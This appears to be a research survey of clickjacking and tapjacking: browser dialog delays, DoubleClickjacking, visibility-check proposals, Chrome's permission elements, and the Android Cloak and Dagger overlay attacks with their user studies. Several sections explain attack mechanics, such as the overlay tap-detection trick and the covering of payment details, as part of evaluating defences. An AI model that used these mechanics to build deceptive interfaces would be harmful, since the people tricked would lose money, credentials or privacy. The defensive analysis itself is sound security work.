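| The same, with a 500-millisecond entry delay | 45 of 73 (62%) | 3 of 73 (4%) |

The ordinary delay did poorly because the simulated attacker knew about it and displayed the Like button about 500 milliseconds before the expected click. An entry delay is harder to plan around because it starts only when the pointer arrives. Padding still mattered, as first-mouseover attack success was 16 of 77 with the entry delay but no padding.

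The two columns differ greatly, and which one to believe depends on what the first-mouseover measure captures. It records only the mouse's path, so a player who recognises the button and presses it at once, not caring, counts as a victim, while one who circles it in confusion counts as persuaded. The re-entry rule alone may also lower the figure, because a player who has to leave the button and come back has entered it twice. The most useful baseline, the first-mouseover rate for players nobody had tricked, is missing.

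The researchers had also tried surveying players after the game, asking whether they had seen the button, clicked it and meant to click it. Some said they had not clicked, although the logs showed them deliberating and then clicking after the defence had blocked a first attempt. The mouse logs were crude evidence, but they were more reliable than the survey.

So the low figures in the right-hand column are decent evidence that the defences stop reflex clicks, but not that the remaining players agreed to anything. In the version without clickjacking, every condition for a sound click held: the button was genuine and visible, the cursor showed its real position, and the players could have stopped to look. This report therefore counts it as persuasion. But although a browser can guarantee players the chance to look, the game removed their reason to, so few of those 83 people can have considered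 whether they liked the page.

### Attacks that leave the button in view

In *Clickjacking Revisited*, Akhawe, He and colleagues argued that a button must be visible for a minimum time for somebody to perceive it, but that this isn't enough, because the person's attention may be elsewhere. They built five games in which a Like button was fully visible for at least a second before the click and the real cursor was visible during the click.

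In one game, blocks fall in the top right corner of the screen while the player's mouse rests on a "sensor" in the bottom left. The player watches the blocks and clicks as each one reaches a hole. During a pause, the attacker replaces the sensor with the Like button. The button stays visible at the edge of the player's vision until the next block falls and the player clicks it.

In another game, clicking an asteroid releases a mineral a fixed distance above it. The mineral vanishes so quickly that players learn to click, move and click again as a single action. The attacker then places an asteroid just below a Like button. By the time the player sees that the mineral is in the wrong place, the second click is often already under way.

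Akhawe and colleagues tested the games on 568 Mechanical Turk workers in July 2013. The falling blocks game fooled 55% of players and the asteroids game fooled 20%. The most successful game fooled 99%. It briefly showed a false cursor veering left, and when players corrected to the right, they moved the real cursor onto the Like button.

These rates should be discounted somewhat because the researchers excluded players who reported clicking knowingly, using the same survey questions that had misled Huang and colleagues. The 99% rate covers only the 71 of 122 players who remained, so about 57% of everyone who played that game both clicked and stayed in the sample. Even that lower rate is far too high for a defence that only checks what was visible and for how long to be adequate.

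Pointer re-entry isn't a complete defence either, because a game could train people to make the required movement. The one strong defence Akhawe and colleagues found was to require a second, confirming click in an unpredictable place. They thought sites would refuse to impose it, but noted that it was also the only defence that worked equally well on touch screens, which have no pointer to track.

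### Activation delays in browser dialogs

Browser makers were dealing with timing attacks on their own dialogs well before anyone coined the word "clickjacking". In 2002 Jesse Ruderman filed a Mozilla bug report, *pop up XPInstall/security dialog when user is about to click*, about the dialog that asks whether to install software. A site that could predict a click could open the dialog just beforehand and get its software installed. Ruderman suggested games that might trick users this way, including a shooting game that gave infinite ammunition to anyone who held down the "i" key, the keyboard shortcut for "Install".

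Ruderman listed three possible fixes, "all of which suck", and preferred a delay of about a second before the Install button worked. Other developers proposed opening the dialog at a random position or adding a checkbox. Ruderman answered that a random position would only make an attack less likely to succeed, and that neither idea would stop keyboard attacks. A page could ask people to delete spam as fast as possible using Tab and Space, and those keys would tick the checkbox too.

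The fix, a two-second delay, arrived in 2004. Firefox's extension dialog already had a delay, which was soon set to three seconds. Ruderman (2004) published the attack that July in *Race conditions in security dialogs*, and it also affected Internet Explorer and Opera. In one example, a page asks the visitor to type the word "only" to prove they are human. Typing the "n" triggers the install dialog, and typing the "y" presses "Yes".

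Microsoft gave Internet Explorer's "Run" button a hidden delay in Windows XP Service Pack 2. According to Mozilla's bug report, the button did nothing for about a second, although it looked normal and even sank when clicked. Chromium's *Add double-click protection to bubbles* later applied a similar rule to the small bubbles in which Chrome asks for permissions, making the browser ignore mouse and touch input for a short period after a bubble appears.

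A short delay doesn't stop somebody who keeps clicking. Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020), in *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions*, built a game in which players lift a basketball by clicking a button very fast. Once a player's clicks were less than 70 milliseconds apart, the game requested webcam access, and the browser's genuine prompt appeared with "Allow" under the pointer. At that speed, a browser with a half-second delay would ignore about seven clicks and accept the eighth.

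Forty people played in each of three browsers. Nineteen players granted the game webcam access in desktop Chrome, which had a delay, compared with 29 in Safari and 38 in Chrome on Android, neither of which had one. The browsers also place their prompts differently, and seven of the Safari players escaped only because their pointer had slipped off the button, so the delay doesn't account for the whole difference. Even a longer delay wouldn't have helped nine of the 19 people tricked in desktop Chrome, who knew that they had pressed "Allow" but didn't know what the prompt was for.

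Google then changed desktop Chrome so that if a prompt appears while someone is clicking, the browser accepts no input until the person has paused for a second. Hazhirpasand and colleagues had also tested Firefox for Android and found no protection. Mozilla confirmed the problem, but according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-6605* (2024), Firefox for Android allowed immediate taps on permission prompts until version 128, in July 2024.

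Delays are also easy to implement incorrectly. In the original report, Ruderman insisted that the delay start when the dialog gains focus, not when it appears, because a site could open the dialog behind another window and reveal it once the delay had ended. More than twenty years later, Tenable's *CVE-2024-2609* describes a Firefox flaw in which the delay could run out while the window was not in focus. In another Firefox flaw, listed by Vulners, a click made a popup disappear in roughly the same time as the delay, so an attacker could use the popup's disappearance to time the delay.

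### DoubleClickjacking

These delays protect the browser's own prompts. A payment page or an OAuth approval page is ordinary web content, so its buttons work as soon as they appear unless the page's owner adds a delay.

In December 2024, Yibelo (2024) described an attack on such pages called DoubleClickjacking, which Hurley (2025) reported in the trade press. It reverses the order of the 2012 attack. The attacker's page opens a new window on top with a prompt to double-click, perhaps as a check that the visitor is human. Behind it, the original window loads the real approval page with the visitor logged in. The first press of the mouse button closes the top window, and the second click lands on "Allow". Because the approval page has already loaded, the attack avoids the slow pop-ups that saved many people in 2012.

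Framing restrictions and `Lax` cookies don't stop the attack, because the approval page is in its own window. Yibelo says that `Strict` cookies don't stop it either. That is harder to accept as a general rule, because browsers withhold those cookies when another site starts the visit. The browser would send them only if the site then reloaded the page itself.

Yibelo demonstrated account takeovers on Salesforce, Slack and Shopify, and wrote that the technique affects almost every website. The demonstrations don't measure what share of visitors would fall for the attack. The best figure for that is still the 48% from 2012.

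Yibelo's keyboard attack, Cross Window Forgery, also needs no frame. If a web address names an element of a page, the browser gives that element the focus. An attacker can open an approval page in a tiny window, using an address that names the approval button, while the visitor is holding down Enter. The browser then presses the button. The attack worked against Coinbase and Yahoo, whose "Allow" buttons had predictable names. Sites can prevent it by giving the button a random name or none. Yibelo reports that browser makers regard the behaviour as intended, and agrees with them.

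For DoubleClickjacking, Yibelo offers site owners a short script that disables a page's buttons until the visitor moves the mouse or presses Tab, and says Dropbox, Stripe and GitHub use something similar. The script is a weaker form of pointer re-entry because it accepts any mouse movement, so a slight shift of the hand between the two clicks could unlock the button. It also activates only on devices with a hovering pointer, so it doesn't protect phones, where Yibelo says the attack works with a double tap.

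Yibelo wants browsers to take over the defense by supporting a header that limits rapid switching between windows during a double-click. It isn't clear that any browser maker has adopted the idea. Chromium 141 flags input that arrives within the double-click interval after a protected view appears, but this check covers the browser's own interface. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-84139* (2026) records a clickjacking flaw in Firefox's handling of events such as clicks, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 155 in September 2026. The entry doesn't describe the attack, so it's unclear whether the flaw is related to DoubleClickjacking.

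### What a delay costs

The three-second delay often frustrated people who installed extensions, and some set it to zero. They assumed that Mozilla had added it to make them read the dialog, which was understandable because the button showed a countdown. In *Race conditions in security dialogs*, Ruderman pointed out that these advanced users were the most exposed, because they type and double-click faster than they react to anything unexpected.

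In Mozilla's *Remove redundant install delay (undo fix for Bug 162020)*, a user later asked for the delay to be removed. Installing an extension by then took two clicks in different parts of the window, which the user thought was enough protection. A developer replied that this might be true with a mouse, but not with a touch screen or with a mouse and keyboard together. The developer added that Chrome also made people wait by showing its dialog slowly, which the user had never noticed. Mozilla kept the delay but planned to halve it to one second. Tenable lists the default in Firefox 102 as 1,000 milliseconds, alongside a security benchmark that recommends 2,000.

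Firefox's usage data suggests that a one-second delay would inconvenience few users. According to a comment on Mozilla's bug tracker, a significant portion of users answered permission prompts between 1.24 and 6.17 seconds after they appeared, spread evenly across that range. A three-second delay would hold up about 36% of those users, a two-second delay about 15%, and a one-second delay none.

A half-second delay inconveniences users even less, and it was enough for nearly everyone in the 2012 double-click test, but those people stopped after two clicks. A developer on Mozilla's bug tracker worried that Firefox's 500-millisecond delay for permission prompts was too short and preferred a full second, without a countdown or greyed-out button that would draw attention to it. Against rapid clicking, Chrome's rule is a better tradeoff than a longer wait for everybody because it delays only people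 who were already clicking when the prompt appeared.

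## Can the browser verify that the person saw the dialog?

Neither framing restrictions nor activation delays check what is on the screen when the click arrives. The browser draws the page, so it seems well placed to make that check. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The browser knows which pixels are on the screen.
2. It knows how the dialog should look.
3. It can therefore refuse a click whenever the two differ.
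4. A click that passes came from somebody who saw the request, so it was informed.

Developers have tried to build this check since 2008. The first three steps proved harder than they look, and completing them doesn't guarantee the fourth.

### ClearClick and its false alarms

Giorgio Maone announced ClearClick, a feature of the Firefox security extension NoScript, on 8 October 2008, the day after the webcam game appeared. When somebody clicks inside a frame from another site, ClearClick takes one picture of the clicked object as it appears on the page and another of the object drawn alone. If an attacker has hidden a Pay button in a transparent frame over a video, the first picture shows the video and the second shows the button. Because the two differ, ClearClick asks the person to confirm the click. The pictures don't include the cursor, so ClearClick checks separately whether the page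 has hidden it.

Huang and colleagues judged ClearClick reasonably effective at detecting hidden and covered targets. But because it is on by default and has no way to identify which frames are sensitive, it must treat every frame from another site as sensitive. It raises false alarms on some sites, and each one adds another confirmation dialog.

ClickIDS, a later extension, tried to reduce the false alarms by warning only when the clicked element overlapped another clickable element. It misses the strip that changes "$12 to Green Street Books" into "$1 to Riverside Animal Shelter", because the strip is only a picture and isn't clickable. ClickIDS also still raised some false alarms. According to Akhawe and colleagues, no browser included a check like ClearClick by default as of 2014.

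### InContext

Huang and colleagues designed their own system, InContext, to avoid false alarms by letting sites say which parts of their pages need protection. It works as follows:

1. The site marks its dialog as sensitive, either in a header or through a script.
2. When a click on the dialog arrives, the browser gets a screenshot from the operating system and crops it to the dialog's position and size.
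3. The browser draws the dialog by itself on a blank surface.
4. It compares the two images and delivers the click only if they match.
5. If they differ, it cancels the click and notifies the site, which can decide what to do next.

ClearClick relied on the browser's own picture of the page. A screenshot from the operating system also captures plug-ins and other programs' windows.

The researchers considered two simpler designs. The browser could check the page's style settings for transparency and overlap, but attackers knew ways to draw over a dialog that this check would miss. Or the site could supply a stored picture of its dialog, as Adobe did for Flash Player's webcam prompt. That works for a prompt that always looks the same, but not for a payment dialog, where the amount changes with each customer. Different browsers may also draw the same page slightly differently.

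If a page could run the comparison at will, it could place a transparent frame over known images and work out the frame's contents from the matches. The same-origin policy exists to prevent such leaks, so InContext runs the comparison only when a person clicks.

Huang and colleagues built a prototype on Internet Explorer 9 and averaged ten runs for each of five elements:

| Element | Size in pixels | Delay added to each click |
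|---|---|---|
| Facebook Like button | 90 × 20 | 12.0 ms |
| Twitter Follow button | 200 × 20 | 13.5 ms |
| Animated image | 468 × 60 | 14.9 ms |
| Google's OAuth page | 450 × 275 | 24.8 ms |
| PayPal checkout | 385 × 550 | 30.9 ms |

The $12 payment dialog, at 400 by 300 pixels, is about the size of Google's page, so checking it would take roughly 25 milliseconds, a delay hardly anybody would notice. Taking the screenshot accounted for 61% of the delay, and the researchers had not tried to optimise the code. The prototype checked display and timing but left out the defences against false cursors, which the researchers only simulated in their user study.

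### The W3C draft

W3C's *User Interface Security Directives for Content Security Policy* (2014) turned these ideas into a proposed web standard. A site would add an `input-protection` directive to its CSP header, and the browser would then run three checks on each click:

1. Has another origin changed how the protected area looks within a set time, 800 milliseconds by default?
2. Has the page hidden the cursor or replaced it with a custom picture?
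3. Does the protected area, as the person sees it, match the same area drawn alone?

If a click failed the browser's check, the browser would block it and could send the site a report. A site could instead choose to receive these clicks marked `unsafe`, and perhaps ask the person to confirm again.

The comparison was so strict that a red tint at 1% opacity over a blue area made every pixel count as different. Sites could relax it by setting a tolerance, the percentage of pixels allowed to differ. The default was zero, but one example in the draft used 15%.

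Even a tiny tolerance for differing pixels would be dangerous for a payment, because the percentage of pixels that differ is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. For example, covering one digit turns "$12" into "$1". If the digit is 10 pixels wide and 16 tall, the attacker has changed 160 of the dialog's 120,000 pixels, or about 0.13%.

Fred Andrews, a participant on W3C's mailing list, doubted that the browser could know what the dialog should look like. People install extensions that add notes or warnings to pages, so the screenshot may differ from the isolated drawing for good reasons. Someone whose security extension had added a warning to the payment dialog might then be unable to pay. Andrews suggested a mode limited to standard buttons and forms, whose appearance the browser would control.

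Hill (2012), who edited the draft and worked at PayPal, replied that standard buttons and forms were "widely loathed and rarely used". Site owners wanted control over buttons such as Like and Pay, and Hill also wanted a defence that worked on existing sites with few changes. The 2014 draft exempted alterations made by the browser or the user's extensions. This is sensible, but it requires the browser to track the source of each alteration to the displayed page.

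Checking what is on the screen turned out to be the harder problem, because browsers increasingly leave the final assembly of a page to the graphics processor (GPU), which combines separate layers into one picture. The code that manages a page sends drawing instructions to the GPU but doesn't get the finished picture back. Huang (2013) explained that a screenshot from the operating system would still work, but a comparison made inside the browser would fail.

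Kaminsky, Huang and Maone (2016), in *User Interface Security and the Visibility API*, dropped pixel comparison. They expected that reading pixels back from the GPU would be too slow, and warned that the timing of such comparisons could leak information between origins. InContext's figures suggest that taking one screenshot per click was fast enough on a desktop computer in 2012. But their design was also meant to notify advertisers whenever their content became visible or hidden, which requires monitoring the page between clicks.

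The redesign prevented the surrounding page from covering the dialog, instead of detecting when it did. The browser would move the protected frame's layer above the rest of the page, so the false "$1" strip would be underneath the real amount. The page could still crop the frame, so the browser would also calculate how much of the dialog was visible. If only the Pay button showed, 4,000 of 120,000 pixels would be visible, about 3%. The site could set a minimum visible share, below which the browser would block clicks. The draft left some cases unsettled, such as a protected frame inside another protected frame.

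No browser maker adopted the specification. In April 2017, Hill (2017) proposed that W3C stop work on it because it had "not attracted any implementer interest", and Veditz (2017) replied that Mozilla agreed. Hill hoped that the next version of another browser feature, Intersection Observer, would serve the same goals.

### Intersection Observer version 2

Intersection Observer originally told a page's script when an element had scrolled into view. Version 2 adds a value called `isVisible`, which is true only if the browser can guarantee that nothing on the page covers or alters the element. According to web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best*, the browser treats an element as invisible in any of these cases:

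- The page has rotated, skewed, shrunk or unevenly stretched it.
- The element, or one that contains it, is even slightly transparent.
- The element, or one that contains it, has a visual filter such as blur or greyscale.
- The browser can't rule out that other page content covers it.

The browser calculates whether an element is visible from rectangles and style settings, without examining pixels. It may wrongly report a visible element as hidden, but it must never report a hidden one as visible. Even an element with an opacity of 0.99 fails the check. Because the calculation takes a lot of computation, a script can receive updates at most once every 100 milliseconds.

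With version 2, the site itself has to refuse clicks. A script inside the frame must record when the button became visible and discard any click that comes too soon. The example on web.dev requires the button to have been visible for at least 800 milliseconds, the same as W3C's default.

A user called somamine7 (2023) overstated the feature's effect in *Support Intersection Observer V2 (isVisible)*, a request to add it to WebKit, the engine behind Safari, by writing that it had "effectively solved clickjacking". Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists support in Chrome since April 2019 and Edge since January 2020, but none in Firefox or Safari, and MDN's *IntersectionObserver* still labels the feature experimental. In a browser without it, web.dev's example assumes that the button is visible, so a click on a hidden button goes through. The conditions for `isVisible`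 also don't mention the cursor or other windows, so a false cursor or an overlapping pop-up could still deceive somebody.

About 9% of page loads use the feature. That figure is weak evidence of its use on confirmation dialogs, since web.dev's main example is an advertisement in a frame. Chrome's original proposal, *Intent to Implement*, likewise described the main purpose as ending "common patterns of fraud and abuse on the web". For a site that adds the script, version 2 is still a good defence against transparent frames and covered text in Chrome and Edge, and it works for widgets that any site may embed.

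### Buttons that the browser draws

A browser can only infer how a site's dialog should look, but it already has the design of its own buttons. Roesner and colleagues used this idea in 2012 for buttons they called access control gadgets. As Huang and colleagues describe them, an app places a gadget in its own interface and the operating system protects the gadget. A genuine click on a camera gadget both requests the camera and gives the app permission to use it. Roesner and colleagues planned for covered gadgets and badly timed clicks, but not for false cursors.

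Chrome now has something similar. Google tested a general `<permission>` element in Chrome 126 to 143, then replaced it with separate elements after Apple and Mozilla objected that a single element for everything was too complex. The first, `<geolocation>`, arrived in Chrome 144, according to Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026). *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* (Viana and Le, 2026) announced one for cameras and microphones from Chrome 151. Chrome Platform Status also describes separate `<camera>` and `<microphone>` elements with the same restrictions.

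The page sets the position of Chrome's button, and the browser supplies the wording, such as "Use location". Clicking the button opens the browser's own confirmation dialog, whereas an access control gadget grants a new permission by itself.

The page can choose colours and sizes only within limits. MDN's *&lt;geolocation&gt;* names clickjacking as one reason for disabling the button, and WICG's *The HTML Permission Elements*, the draft specification, lists the conditions. With explanations from Piccalilli's *a look at the geolocation html element and how it works*, they cover most of the tricks in this table:

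| What a page might try | What the browser does |
|---|---|
| Make the button transparent | Resets its opacity to 1 |
| Make the text tiny or match it to the background | Disables the button |
| Cover or distort the button | Disables it |
| Crop it or push part of it off the screen | Disables it |
| Move it under the pointer | Disables it while it is moving |
| Add it to the page just before a click | Disables it for a short time |

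*Introduction to the new HTML element &lt;geolocation&gt;* (matuzo.at) reports tests with black text on a black background, tiny text and negative margins, which could not confirm that Chrome restricted any of them. According to MDN, poor contrast and tiny text disable the button without correcting its appearance, so the restriction would show only when somebody pressed it. This may explain part of the result.

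WICG's list omits hidden and false cursors, which Roesner and colleagues also overlooked. The omission is less serious than it would be for a button that granted access at once, because an attacker still needs a second click on the confirmation dialog.

Chrome for Developers (2026) says in its notes on Chrome 151 that the new elements give the browser "a trusted signal of the user's intent". The published trial results don't test this claim. Zoom had 46.9% fewer camera and microphone errors, and the property site Immobiliare.it had 20% more successful location requests, which shows that the button helps people who want to share something. But a button that tricked people into sharing would also increase successful requests, so only a study with simulated attacks, like the one in 2012, could show whether the restrictions work.

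Other browsers may also add the button. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2025) recorded support from Mozilla and no position from WebKit, though matuzo.at later described both as positive. One reviewer of that proposal had heard concerns that the restrictions were too tight and that sites might not adopt the button. Hill predicted much the same about standard buttons in 2012. The approach is also hard to extend to payments, because "Use location" means the same thing on every site, while "Pay $12 to Green Street Books" contains details that only the payment service knows.

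Pixels also don't matter to screen reader users, who hear a label instead. WICG's *The HTML Geolocation Element* leaves open whether the accessibility attributes that a page can set on the button need restrictions like those on its appearance. Until those attributes are restricted, the checks protect sighted users better than screen reader users.

### Visible but unnoticed

Akhawe and colleagues designed their five games to test what problems would remain even if the browser could do everything the first three steps require. No browser had implemented the W3C draft, so they built the games to comply with its rules and kept the Like button in view for longer than the draft's default of 800 milliseconds.

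The right-hand column below counts the excluded players as not fooled, which makes it the more cautious figure.

| Game | Human limit | Fooled, after exclusions | Fooled, of all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false cursor veers left and the player corrects to the right | Confusion about the cursor's position | 99% | 57% |
| The player watches falling blocks and clicks elsewhere | Poor detail at the edge of vision | 55% | 46% |
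| An asteroid turns red as it passes under the Like button | Difficulty cancelling a prompted click | 53% | 27% |
| A fast object stops just short of the Like button | Misjudging the position of moving objects | 29% | 21% |
| The player repeats a click, a movement and a second click | Difficulty interrupting a practised sequence | 20% | 17% |

Akhawe and colleagues used a simple model in which a person pays attention to something, perceives what it is, and then acts. They called the model crude, but it shows where a visibility check falls short.

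A person may not pay attention to a button even when it is in plain view, as in the falling blocks game. In the cursor game, small objects move around near the Like button. The player learns to ignore that area as a distraction, and the objects make the real cursor hard to recognise when it reappears there.

People can misperceive what is on the screen even when they are looking at it. The game with the fast object uses the flash-lag illusion, in which people see a moving object slightly ahead of its true position. One explanation is that the brain compensates for its own processing time by predicting where the object will be. Players who aim at the predicted position overshoot and click the Like button.

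Action can run ahead of both. In the red asteroid game, the colour change starts a click and the sight of the Like button starts an attempt to cancel it. The researchers treated this as a race. Let *G* be the time from the colour change to the click, *D* the delay before the player notices the Like button, and *S* the time needed to stop. The click goes through if:

*G* < *D* + *S*

For example, if *G* is 350 milliseconds and *D* and *S* are 200 milliseconds each, the attempt to stop comes 50 milliseconds too late. An attacker can increase *D* with distractions and reduce *G* by rewarding fast clicks.

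The researchers found a weakness in most of the defences they considered. Banning custom cursors near a sensitive button would stop the cursor game, but it would also prevent a video site with a Like button from hiding the pointer during playback. Darkening the rest of the screen might attract attention, but a game could repeat the effect until players ignored it. A delay after the pointer enters the button doesn't help in the falling blocks game, where the pointer is already over the button. Software that monitored the whole screen for several seconds would use a lot of processing power and still need an accurate model of human perception.

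If a click passes a well-built visibility check, the complete dialog was therefore on the screen, unaltered, for a set time. Such a check would stop an attacker from getting a payment out of one ordinary click on a fake Play button. To get around it, Akhawe and colleagues had to persuade people to play a game for up to two minutes. But the check doesn't establish that the person was looking at the dialog or understood it. It also can't detect a false explanation placed beside the dialog, a gap W3C acknowledged in its draft.

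Akhawe and colleagues thought the strongest defence was to require a second click in an unpredictable place. This provides a different kind of evidence, because the person has to look for the button to press it. They argued for this defence but didn't test it, and finding the button doesn't show that the person has read the amount.

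## Overlays on Android and the Cloak and Dagger research

The browser checks described so far apply to a single page. On Android, the overlay can belong to a different app from the one it covers. It can hide a bank's payment dialog or a system permission prompt, and the app underneath has almost no way to detect it.

### Android's stack of windows

Each screen of an Android app has its own window, which usually fills the display, and Android stacks the windows from back to front. An app needs the overlay permission, `SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW`, to keep a window floating over other apps indefinitely. The settings menu calls this drawing or displaying over other apps. Facebook used it for "chat heads", which keep a conversation within reach while the person uses another app. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 35.4% of the 500 most popular apps on Google Play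 created overlays.

Any app can also show a "toast", a brief message over whatever is on the screen. Toasts need no permission, as CommonsWare's *SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, Android O, and Disappointment* (2017) explains, and early tapjacking attacks relied on them. Niemietz's 2012 talk *UI Redressing Attacks on Android Devices*, based on a paper with Jörg Schwenk, credits Jack Mannino with demonstrating a toast enlarged to fill the display. Taps pass through a toast to the app behind it, so an attacker could draw a harmless-looking app on the toast and open a different one underneath.

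Niemietz and Schwenk used tapjacking to change contacts, place phone calls and install apps in the background. A malicious app could open only a limited set of screens directly. They reached other screens by having the victim's taps navigate through the home screen, which took more taps. They proposed that Android place a "Tapjacking Security Layer" behind the foreground app to block any taps that passed through it.

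### Catching a tap or letting it through

An overlay can catch a tap or let it through to the window behind, but not both. If it catches the tap, the app that drew the overlay receives the exact position and the window behind receives nothing. The app doesn't receive the position of a tap that its overlay lets through. Without this rule, an app could lay invisible overlays on the keyboard, record every key and pass the taps on without anyone noticing.

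The rule also makes it hard to steal several taps in a row. Suppose a malicious app needs three taps on three different buttons in the Settings app. It covers Settings with a picture that lets taps through, but it can't tell whether the person has tapped the right spot. It therefore has to guess when to change the picture. If each guess has a 70% chance of being right, all three are right only about 34% of the time. After a wrong guess, the picture no longer matches the screen behind it, and the person may notice something odd.

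### The accessibility service

An accessibility service is a background program that helps people with disabilities use other apps. Esper, a software vendor, gives the examples of TalkBack, which reads a dialog aloud to a blind person, and Switch Access, which can press "yes" or "no" for somebody with limited mobility. These tasks require reading other apps' windows and pressing their buttons, so Android allows accessibility services to do both. It notifies them when the person taps a button, moves to another field or receives a notification, and it lets them inspect everything on the screen except the text in password fields.

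Because these powers are so broad, Android requires users to turn on each service by hand. In the versions that researchers attacked in 2017, this took three taps in Settings: on the app's name, a switch, and the OK button of a warning.

### From one permission to the other

*Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) showed how an app with the overlay permission could trick a user into making those three taps, and what the app could do once it had both permissions.

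"Cloak and Dagger" describes the interface as a feedback loop in which the screen shows something, the person responds, and the phone acts and shows the result. An attacker who controls only part of the loop is likely to get caught. With overlays alone, a fake login form can collect a password, but the real login never happens and the victim wonders why. With an accessibility service alone, malware can install an app, but the victim can watch the buttons being pressed. An attacker with both permissions can see which screen is open, press its buttons, and cover the result with whatever the person expects to see.

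To get the second permission, their app opened the real Settings screen and covered it with a fake tutorial. The cover consisted of several overlays that caught taps, arranged around a hole over the button the attacker wanted pressed. Taps in the hole went through to Settings.

The researchers found a way to learn when somebody had tapped in the hole. Android lets an overlay request a notice of taps outside its own area. For privacy, the notice gives the true position only if the tap landed on the same app. If another app received the tap, the notice gives the position as (0, 0). With only one hole, this precaution gives the tap away:

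1. The person taps the cover at, say, (300, 900). The notice reads (300, 900), so the tutorial stays as it is.
2. The person taps in the hole. The notice reads (0, 0), which can only mean that the hidden button received the tap.
3. The app moves the hole to the next button and shows the next page of the tutorial.

The malicious app no longer relies on guesswork, so the attack still works if the person taps in the wrong places or pauses for ten minutes between steps.

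The last of the three taps was on the warning's OK button, where Android had begun to check for obscured touches. The researchers bypassed this check by leaving the button uncovered and hiding only the warning around it. The same technique is used on payment dialogs when an attacker covers the payee and the amount but leaves the Pay button exposed.

### What the app could do with both permissions

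Once the service was on, the app played a video of about 20 seconds. Behind the video, it allowed installation from outside the Play Store, installed a second malicious app, granted that app every permission, and cleared the list of recently used apps.

To steal a password, the app waited until the user opened Facebook, then drew its own password field and login button over the real ones. After the user typed the password and pressed the fake button, the app copied the password into the real field, pressed the real button and removed the overlays. The user was then logged in as expected, which is hard to achieve with ordinary phishing.

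Fratantonio and colleagues also showed that an accessibility service could read a PIN entered on the lock screen, then unlock the phone later and use other apps while the screen stayed dark. They could not unlock a phone protected by a pattern, because they found no way for the service to swipe. With the overlay permission alone, they could record typing by placing an invisible overlay on each key and using Android's obscured-touch flag to work out which key the user tapped.

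### How easily an app got the permissions

From Android 6.0, users normally had to turn on the overlay permission by hand, but apps installed from the Play Store received it automatically. CommonsWare had pointed this out more than a year before the research drew attention to it. Fratantonio and colleagues believed that Google had done this on purpose, because a prompt would have annoyed the hundreds of millions of people who used apps that needed overlays. The researchers also submitted an app that requested both the overlay and accessibility permissions and could download and run any code, and the Play Store approved it within hours.

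It is not entirely clear when the automatic grant ended. Zhou and colleagues say it applied before Android 7. The *Cloak & Dagger* website (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) still described it as current in June 2017 and listed Android 7.1.2 among the vulnerable versions. The website is probably the better evidence, since the researchers were testing phones at the time.

Of 4,455 top apps on the Play Store, 454 (10.2%) requested the overlay permission, 24 used the accessibility service, and only 17 required both. None of the 24 was purely for people with disabilities, and most were security tools such as password managers. The researchers argued that Google could review so few apps by hand. That seems right for the popular apps, but the count excludes less popular ones, and malware from an unknown developer would start among those.

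### The study of 20 people

The researchers tested the attacks on 20 people from the institution where they ran the study, recruited through mailing lists and word of mouth. They told participants that they were checking whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects. Each participant did two tasks on a phone that the researchers supplied:

- Go through a tutorial by pressing "Start Tutorial", "Next" and "OK", then watch the video. During the attack, the three taps turned on the accessibility service, and the app installed its malicious companion behind the video.
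- Log in to Facebook with a test account. During the attack, the app stole the password.

Participants did each task twice, once with the attack and once without, in random order.

Nobody suspected an attack in either task. In the first, a few people reported unrelated differences: one thought the video was shorter during the attack, and another thought it was longer. In the second, 18 people noticed nothing. The other two saw graphical glitches after triggering bugs, one by tapping the username field and the other by pressing Enter instead of the login button.

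The researchers then revealed that the app was malicious and let participants explore the phone, but nobody worked out what had happened. One person found the second app, named "Google Parental Control", and thought it was part of the system. Two of the 20 participants knew what the overlay permission was, five knew what an accessibility service was, and nobody knew both.

A sample of 20 can't show that nobody would notice. Even if 14% of people could spot the attack, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in 20. The participants weren't a random sample, since they all came from one research institution. They also used somebody else's phone and a test account, so they had little reason to be careful. Unlike a real victim, though, they had a run without the attack to compare it with and knew to look for differences.

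The study is therefore good evidence that the attack leaves few visible signs. It doesn't measure how many people would install such an app or finish its tutorial, because the researchers had already installed it and asked everybody to do the tutorial. The much larger clickjacking studies by Huang and colleagues and by Akhawe and colleagues instead measured how often an attack succeeds.

### A flag for sensitive widgets

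Fratantonio and colleagues argued that Android's basic mistake was to treat every widget alike. (A widget is an element such as a button, switch or text field.) They proposed a flag that developers could set on a widget, a screen or a whole app to mark it as sensitive. Android would then enforce several rules:

- While the person is using an app that shows a marked widget, other apps' overlays stay invisible.
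- Android ignores taps if anything has covered the widget in the past few seconds.
- Accessibility services can't press marked buttons, though they can still fill in text fields.
- Accessibility services can't read marked text and receive no notice when somebody taps a marked widget.

A payment app could mark its dialog and leave Android to detect overlays and decide what to do about a suspicious tap. The "few seconds" rule is an activation delay like those in browser dialogs, but it restarts whenever something covers the widget.

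Some legitimate apps would lose features. LastPass, for instance, used an overlay to offer to fill in a password. For such apps, the researchers proposed a standard popup whose shape the system controls and which names the app responsible.

The rules on accessibility services have a more serious drawback. Someone who relies on an independent screen reader might not hear the amount in a marked payment dialog, and someone who uses a switch device might not be able to press Pay. The researchers suggested exempting services that carry the system's signature and called this a reasonable compromise. That exemption would still exclude people whose needs the system's own tools don't meet.

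The flag also protects only what developers remember to mark, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged.

### Google's response

*Cloak & Dagger*, a July 2017 conference talk by Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, gave a timeline of Google's replies to the accessibility attacks, which the researchers had reported on 22 August 2016. Google first marked the report "won't fix", then rated it high severity in October, and returned to "won't fix" in November because limiting accessibility services "would render the device unusable". In May 2017, Google promised to update the documentation. It then removed the note saying that accessibility events would not reveal passwords, a change the researchers summed up as "Patch the documentation, not the code".

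Google had a point about accessibility, since a screen reader needs to read the screen. But that doesn't explain why it automatically granted the overlay permission, which helped attackers get accessibility access. Google's reward programme for security researchers also generally excluded tapjacking, so they had less reason to look for it.

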